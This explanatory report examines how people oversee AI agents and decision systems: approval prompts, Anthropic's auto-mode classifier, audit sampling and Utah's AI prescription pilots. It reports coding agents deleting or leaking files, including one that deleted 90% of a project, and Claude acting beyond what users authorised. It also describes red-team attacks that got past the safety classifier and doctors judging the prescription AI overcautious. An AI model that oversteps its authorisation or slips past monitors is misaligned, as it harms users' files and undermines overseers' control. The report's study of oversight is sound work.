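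Public complaints show what can happen when nobody supervises an agent. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 reports, mostly from GitHub issues, of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let them do so. They labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories, then had an agent label all 290 and checked its labels.

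The user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 cases, the user had approved everything automatically, often in what programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. At least six cases involved both problems.

Even a careful user can miss a risk when an approval prompt gives too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent prompts of this kind lead people to allow everything. People may also turn off protection that blocks legitimate work. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

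The 290 reports cannot show how often automatic approval causes harm, because people complain mainly about disasters and the total number of sessions is unknown. Automatic approval may appear in more reports than uninformative prompts because it is more common or easier to recognise in a complaint, rather than because it is more dangerous.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It lists the files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and prompts the user in advance only for sensitive access, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, it required fewer user decisions than the usual prompts, with the same 99% success rate. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent detected and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. A tired user might not reject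 them, but the list comes from the file system rather than from the agent that made the mistake.

### From asking people to asking a classifier

Anthropic responded to the approval figures by replacing most prompts with auto mode, an automated check. Read-only actions and edits inside the project run without review, while a classifier decides whether to allow riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

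Auto mode was optional at first. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. It called this a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. By then it was comparing auto mode with what users typically do, not with careful review. Its evidence included the experiment in which 1,053 testers stopped few dangerous commands, and a comparison of harm in flagged sessions. On October 22, it said the default would extend to most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Enterprise customers would get notice before their default changed. A person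 still takes over if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

The announcement also cites the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. For example, in a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, Anthropic's classifier blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. That means it approved a larger share than users do, although the two sets of actions were different. The planted commands, not the approval rate, showed that the testers were poor reviewers.

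### Did companies become more cautious?

Surveys appear to show companies moving the other way over the same summer. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. The share of firms that allowed or planned changes to live systems without human review fell from 75% in July to 56% in August.

The 56% combines two answers about letting an agent deploy a code or system change based on automated test results alone. In August, 32% already allowed this for certain low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were building towards it within a year. These percentages exclude firms that do not use autonomous agents. Among all 140 respondents, the total was 47%.

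The choice of base also affects the comparison with an earlier survey. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) gives a figure of 66% for June, which seems to cover all 157 respondents, so the comparable August figure is 47%, not 56%. Between June and August, the share of firms that said they already allowed unreviewed changes went from 34% to 27%, a difference small enough to be chance. The share building towards them fell from 33% to 20%. Most of the decline was therefore in the share of firms planning to allow such changes.

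Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop from July to August. It was 19 points, and the margin of error for the difference would be about 12 points if July's survey, like August's, had about 118 respondents with agents. Differences between the samples are a bigger concern, because each survey drew a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. The share of respondents with the final say over AI purchases rose from 44% to 53%. That change can't explain the drop, since those people were more willing than average to allow unreviewed changes in both months. Among them, the share willing to do so also fell, from 88% to 61%. But the firms could differ in other ways, such as industry or how long they had used agents.

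The surveys suggest that attitudes changed among VentureBeat's respondents, but surveying the same firms again would be a much better test. In August, 61% of firms that test agents before release said that an agent had passed testing and then failed in front of a customer within the past year. Such failures are a plausible reason for caution, though Plumb notes that the data do not establish a cause.

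In a larger survey in the autumn, over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). This does not establish how much human approval their firms require, because a firm could truthfully give that answer about an agent that labels tickets and still require a person to approve every change to its software.

### Why a high acceptance rate is not enough for promotion

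A team with a month of approvals may be tempted to promote its AI because people accepted 97% of its proposals. But if a reviewer never rejects a correct proposal, her rejection rate is the AI's error rate multiplied by her catch rate. The same 3% of rejections can therefore come from very different systems:

| Reviewer's catch rate | AI's error rate | Errors that take effect per 1,000 proposals |
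|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 0 |
| 50% | 6% | 30 |
| 20% | 15% | 120 |
| 5% | 60% | 570 |

A rising acceptance rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose acceptance climbs from 90% to 97% over six months. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, the AI's error rate has fallen from 10% to 3%. But the AI could also have been wrong 15% of the time throughout, while the share of those errors the reviewer caught fell from 67% to 20%. The log would look the same in both cases. The code-review study has this problem on a larger scale.

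Needless rejections, which were common at T-Tech, complicate the calculation further, and a high average can still hide missed urgent tickets.

When acceptance is used to decide how much an AI may do alone, the AI can also gain autonomy because operators are checking less carefully. T-Tech sets its confidence threshold partly by which proposals operators accept. If they approve more wrong proposals, the threshold can fall and the system will handle more cases without them.

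A sudden fall in acceptance is more useful than a rise. Habituation pushes the rate up, so a drop more likely means that the AI, the tickets or the reviewers' instructions have changed. The team can go back to checking the affected part of the queue more closely while it finds out which.

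## Review after the AI has acted: audits and staged pilots

Once an AI acts without approval, a team learns how well the AI is doing from the items people check afterwards, because there are no acceptances or refusals to count. How the team picks those items largely determines which errors it finds.

### The log, the verdict and the repair

Post-hoc review starts with a log, which should include everything a shadow log does. It should also record any side effects of each action, such as an email to the customer, and the values the action replaced, without which nobody can reliably undo the change.

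The log also has to include tickets that the AI did not change. Suppose every new ticket starts as "normal" and the log records only changes. If the AI misses an urgent ticket, that ticket never enters the log, so no sample from the log can contain it. A team can avoid this by drawing its sample from the incoming queue.

As Bono's phishing trial suggests, the reviewer should record her own answer before she sees the AI's. If she disagrees with the AI and a colleague backs her, she restores the ticket. The team should then search the log for similar mistakes. A reviewer who checks 5% of tickets sees about one error in 20, so correcting only those errors helps few customers. But if she finds one checkout failure in the billing queue, a search for checkout tickets filed since that morning's update might turn up a dozen more.

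Correcting the AI can introduce new errors. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack the classifier behind auto mode, then strengthened the classifier against the attacks that got through. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version missed 12% of that set, as it did across both sets combined, the new version caught about 6% of the attacks that the old one had missed and let through nearly 2% that the old one had caught, both as shares of the whole set. A support team that retests only the mishandled tickets its audit found would see the improvement but miss any new errors on tickets the AI used to handle correctly.

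### Which tickets to check

In the example queue, ten of the 500 daily tickets are urgent. If the AI misses 5% of those, it misses one every two days. A reviewer who checks a random 5% of all tickets, or 25 a day, has a one in 20 chance of seeing each miss, so she finds one every 40 days on average. By then the AI has missed about 20 urgent tickets. At a minute and a half per ticket, she has spent 25 hours reviewing, about three times the working day lost to one missed ticket.

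A random sample is still useful because it gives a direct estimate of the error rate across the whole queue and reveals common errors quickly. If the AI sends 5% of all tickets to the wrong team, the reviewer finds more than one misrouted ticket a day.

She can find misses faster by checking more of the tickets that are likely to be misses. Suppose the AI scores each ticket's urgency from 0 to 100 and marks it urgent at 50 or above. Fifty tickets a day score just below the threshold, and they include 80% of the missed urgent tickets. If she checks 20 of those 50 and five of the other 440 unflagged tickets, she still reads 25 a day but finds a miss about every six days.

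Oversampling near the threshold fails when the AI is confidently wrong. If it mistakes the shop owner's checkout failure for a question about an invoice, the ticket might score 3. The wait for a miss depends heavily on how many are like that:

| Share of misses just below the threshold | Average wait with oversampling | Average wait with a random 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 days | 40 days |
| 10% | 40 days | 40 days |
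| None | 176 days | 40 days |

The team can't easily tell which row describes its own AI, because the reviewer checks only 150 of the 13,200 low-scoring tickets in a month. If she finds no misses among them, the miss rate could still be as high as 2% under the 3/*n* bound, or 264 missed tickets. An AI that misses 5% would miss only 15 in the whole queue. It therefore makes sense to run a plain random audit for a while before relying on the scores, or to choose some tickets by signs that don't come from the AI. For example, ordinary software could pick out tickets marked normal that contain the words "can't pay".

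Oversampling also distorts the raw error rate. Each ticket she checks near the threshold represents 2.5 tickets, while each low-scoring one represents 88. If the team counts them equally, the miss rate among unflagged tickets will look about six times as high as it is.

A third option is to check the tickets that people complain about. If 60% of customers with a missed urgent ticket write again within a day, the team hears about a miss roughly every three days with little searching. But customers complain only about errors that they notice and that hurt them, so complaints won't reveal minor tickets, such as a question about fonts, that were wrongly sent to the front of the queue.

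| Sample | Errors it finds well | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Common errors of any kind | Rare errors |
| Risk-weighted | Errors the team expects, such as borderline scores | Confident errors and new kinds of problem |
| Complaint-driven | Errors that quickly hurt someone | Errors in the customer's favour, and errors that affect people who give up |

### When to return to approval

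A demotion rule has to work with the few errors that the sample finds. Suppose a new payment provider raises the AI's miss rate from 5% to 20%, and the team returns the AI to approval if a random 5% audit finds two misses within 30 days. In any 30-day period, the team has about an 80% chance of demoting the AI at the higher miss rate, but also a 17% chance at the old rate, so it would fairly often demote an AI whose miss rate hadn't changed.

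Because the oversampled audit finds more misses, the team can use a better rule. With a limit of ten misses in 30 days, the team would catch the deterioration about 99% of the time and wrongly demote an unchanged AI about 3% of the time. These figures assume that 80% of misses still score just below the threshold, and a new kind of ticket could easily change that share. Complaints and the random part of the audit therefore need their own limits. The team can also apply each limit to one slice at a time, as T-Tech does.

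The team can also get enough data by planting test tickets in the queue, much as AWS mixes artificial cases into live traffic. If the team plants five reworded urgent tickets from the past each day, it will have 150 known cases after a month, though these won't include any new kinds of urgent ticket. An AI that misses 5% of them will miss seven or eight.

### How outcomes mislead

In shadow mode, a worker makes their own decision on every ticket. After promotion, the record holds only the AI's decision and the outcome, which depends partly on that decision. If the AI sends a ticket to billing and billing manages to answer it, the ticket counts as correctly routed under Softtech's measure, even if payments engineering would have found a fault that affected other shops. A model retrained on this record will learn to send such tickets to billing.

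Wrongly closed tickets are worse, because the customer may be the only person who knows about the mistake. Suppose the AI wrongly closes 20 tickets in a week. Eight customers reopen theirs, five write a new ticket with a different subject line, and seven give up. The weekly report shows only the eight reopened tickets. If the company then hides the reopen button behind a help page, that number will fall even though the service has become worse.

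If people routed a random sample of tickets by hand, as in the comparison suggested for tools like Ericsson's, the team would again have a fair standard for judging the AI. The team could also ask a random sample of customers, a day after the AI closes their tickets, whether the problem is solved. Some won't reply, but those who do will include people who would never have complained.

### Delay and the cost of repair

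Even when a change is easy to reverse in the software, its effects can be permanent, as with the shop owner's lost day of sales. The cost of an error, *C* in the rule for letting an AI act alone, therefore grows until somebody notices the error, and it is largest for errors that nobody notices.

The timing of the review matters as much as its size. If errors occur evenly through an eight-hour day and the reviewer reads her 25 tickets at five o'clock, an error in her sample has been in effect for four hours on average. If she instead reads about three each hour, the average falls to half an hour. She reads the same number of tickets, although the interruptions may slow her other work.

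A company can also delay the part of an action that it can't take back. The AI could mark a ticket as a duplicate immediately but wait until the next morning to close it and email the customer. This gives the reviewer time to correct the ticket while a mistake is still easy to fix. A delay doesn't help when the AI misses an urgent ticket, because the harm comes from nobody acting on it.

### Harm in flagged coding sessions

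Anthropic has published an audit that compares automatic checks with human approval. It covers Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A language model regraded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

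Of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a lower rate in auto mode at every severity it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and the rates of harm in ordinary use are probably much lower. To tell which mode is safer overall, we would also need to know what share of each mode's sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions of each kind, about six manual sessions and seven auto-mode sessions would then be both flagged and seriously harmful, and auto mode would look slightly worse.

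A difference in flagging is plausible, though Anthropic gives no figures on it. At the payroll company Gusto, auto mode had blocked an action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. If blocked actions tend to attract flags, many harmless sessions would be flagged, lowering the share of flagged sessions that are harmful.

Users also chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have been doing less dangerous work. But auto mode allows longer sessions, with more opportunities for harm in each, which would bias the comparison against it. Anthropic does not report the number of sessions, so the uncertainty in the two percentages is unknown. The audit is consistent with the planted-command experiment, but on its own it is weak evidence that auto mode causes less harm.

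### Appeals in content moderation

Appeals against removed posts are a natural source of audit data for content moderation, but Gabani names them as one of three particularly underdeveloped areas in research on language models for fraud detection and moderation. Another is how well such systems keep working as abuse changes over time, which is the focus of only one of his 18 fraud sources. Only one of his 14 moderation sources offers primary evidence from people, though the moderation papers do include audits of whether systems treat different groups fairly. Gabani covers mostly academic work, so platforms may well have better figures that they do not publish.

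Appeal figures alone can't show how often an AI removes posts wrongly. Suppose an AI removes 10,000 posts, 500 users appeal, and reviewers restore 200 of the posts. Reviewers reversed 40% of the appealed removals, but the known errors are only 2% of all removals. The true error rate could be much higher, because many people don't bother to appeal. Checking a random 300 of the 9,500 unappealed removals would give a better estimate. Appeals against removals also can't reveal harmful posts that the AI left up, which are the moderation equivalent of missed urgent tickets.

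The same problem applies to security alerts, since an attacker will not report that the AI dismissed an alert about him.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Two medical pilots in Utah set out in advance how many cases doctors would check at each stage. In the first, which began in January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic decides whether a request to renew a prescription is routine or needs a doctor. Under the plan described in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI then works alone, calling in a clinician only when its rules require it.

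Counting each group of medicines separately is a strength, because a good record on asthma inhalers is weak evidence about heart drugs. Finding no errors in 250 requests puts the error rate below about 1.2%, and finding none in the next 1,000 puts it below 0.3%. However, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only a 10% sample in the second phase. If that means 100 of the 1,000 requests, finding no errors would only put the error rate below 3%.

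In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed that 9%, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

That 97% is generous, because a second opinion could only turn a disagreement into an agreement. Suppose the second doctor had reviewed every renewal and been exactly as strict as the first. Each would have held back 9% of renewals, including the same 3%, so both would have approved only 85%. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical licensing board report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. This suggests that many disagreements were matters of judgment, but it doesn't show which renewals were safe.

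The doctors also judged each case from information the AI had gathered. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that the pilot excluded drugs that need regular laboratory monitoring. But Nonalgorithmic points out that the list of eligible drugs includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that needs blood tests for safe use, and cites researchers who found no public evidence that the AI can access test results. As they put it, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A reviewer who works only from the AI's record will also miss any data the AI lacked, whether she reads the record before or after the renewal.

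Doctors considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* quotes the state as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. If it does, the count of 250 should start again.

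From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to figures that Nonalgorithmic takes from a report by the radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI over safety. If about 600 renewals were reviewed, that is roughly 2%. At that rate, there would be 10 such renewals in every 500 that the AI issued, and a random 10% check would, on average, find one and miss nine.

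Doctronic reports no adverse events. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. This safety evidence depends on people noticing and reporting problems, and a patient whose blood pressure slowly worsens on an outdated dose may never connect it with a renewal that took a minute.

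Independent checking of Utah's pilot came late. In April, the state's medical licensing board, which said it had learned of the pilot only after launch, asked for it to be suspended. Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) replied that a licensed physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, had criticised the lack of a plan for independent evaluation after deployment, according to Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, using ten volunteer clinicians.

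Seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving every renewal. The five-month results therefore apply only to the approval stage and do not show how well later review would work.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

The second pilot lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for topical acne treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions every day. After that, a doctor reviews a sample each week until the pilot ends on October 5, 2027. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), instead reports that the second stage ends with the 500th patient overall, which would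 mean it covers 400 patients.

The chance that the reviewed cases include at least one error depends on how common the error is:

| True error rate | Among 100 patients | Among 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |

The first stage is therefore long enough to expose an AI that often picks the wrong cream, and the second can expose one that does so for one patient in 100. Neither is likely to reveal an error that affects one patient in 1,000, and both depend on the doctor recognising the error.

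Errors are even harder to detect in small groups of patients. Doctors usually avoid prescribing retinoids, a common type of acne treatment, during pregnancy. If the AI can prescribe one and 2% of patients are pregnant, the second stage includes about ten pregnant patients. Even if the AI treats all ten correctly, it could be wrong for as many as a quarter of pregnant patients.

Some errors also take time to appear. If the AI mistakes another skin condition for acne, a doctor reviewing the same photograph the next day may make the same mistake. The evidence would come weeks later, when the treatment fails, so the pilot needs to follow up with patients as well as review decisions.

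Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If they disagree with 4% during the pilot, the first stage will produce about four disagreements and the second about 20. As ASCO AI in Oncology describes the plan, each stage ends after a set number of patients, regardless of how many errors the AI makes. A stricter plan would also set in advance how many serious errors would keep the AI in the first stage or send it back there.

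The risks are lower than in many medical uses. The AI can choose only from treatments that people have approved in advance, it cannot prescribe pills, and the pilot excludes severe acne. A patient who gets the wrong cream can usually stop using it. In the second stage, a doctor can tell her about the mistake within a day or so. In the third stage, she may wait a week, and she hears nothing if her case is not in the sample.

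The consumer group Public Citizen objects to staged pilots in general, arguing in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that they turn continuous human review into occasional review. That is true, and it matters most for rare, serious errors, which a sample will seldom include. But in the experiments on approval, people also missed many errors when they reviewed everything, so continuous review may provide less protection than Public Citizen assumes.

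### The EU's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so post-hoc review can in principle satisfy it. That is harder to argue when a decision causes harm before anyone can reverse it.

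The Act's high-risk list includes triage systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for ambulances, police or firefighters, or triage emergency patients, as well as systems that filter job applications. Systems that sort ordinary support tickets or bug reports are not on the list. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems on the list, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, which would usually include software that prioritises X-rays.
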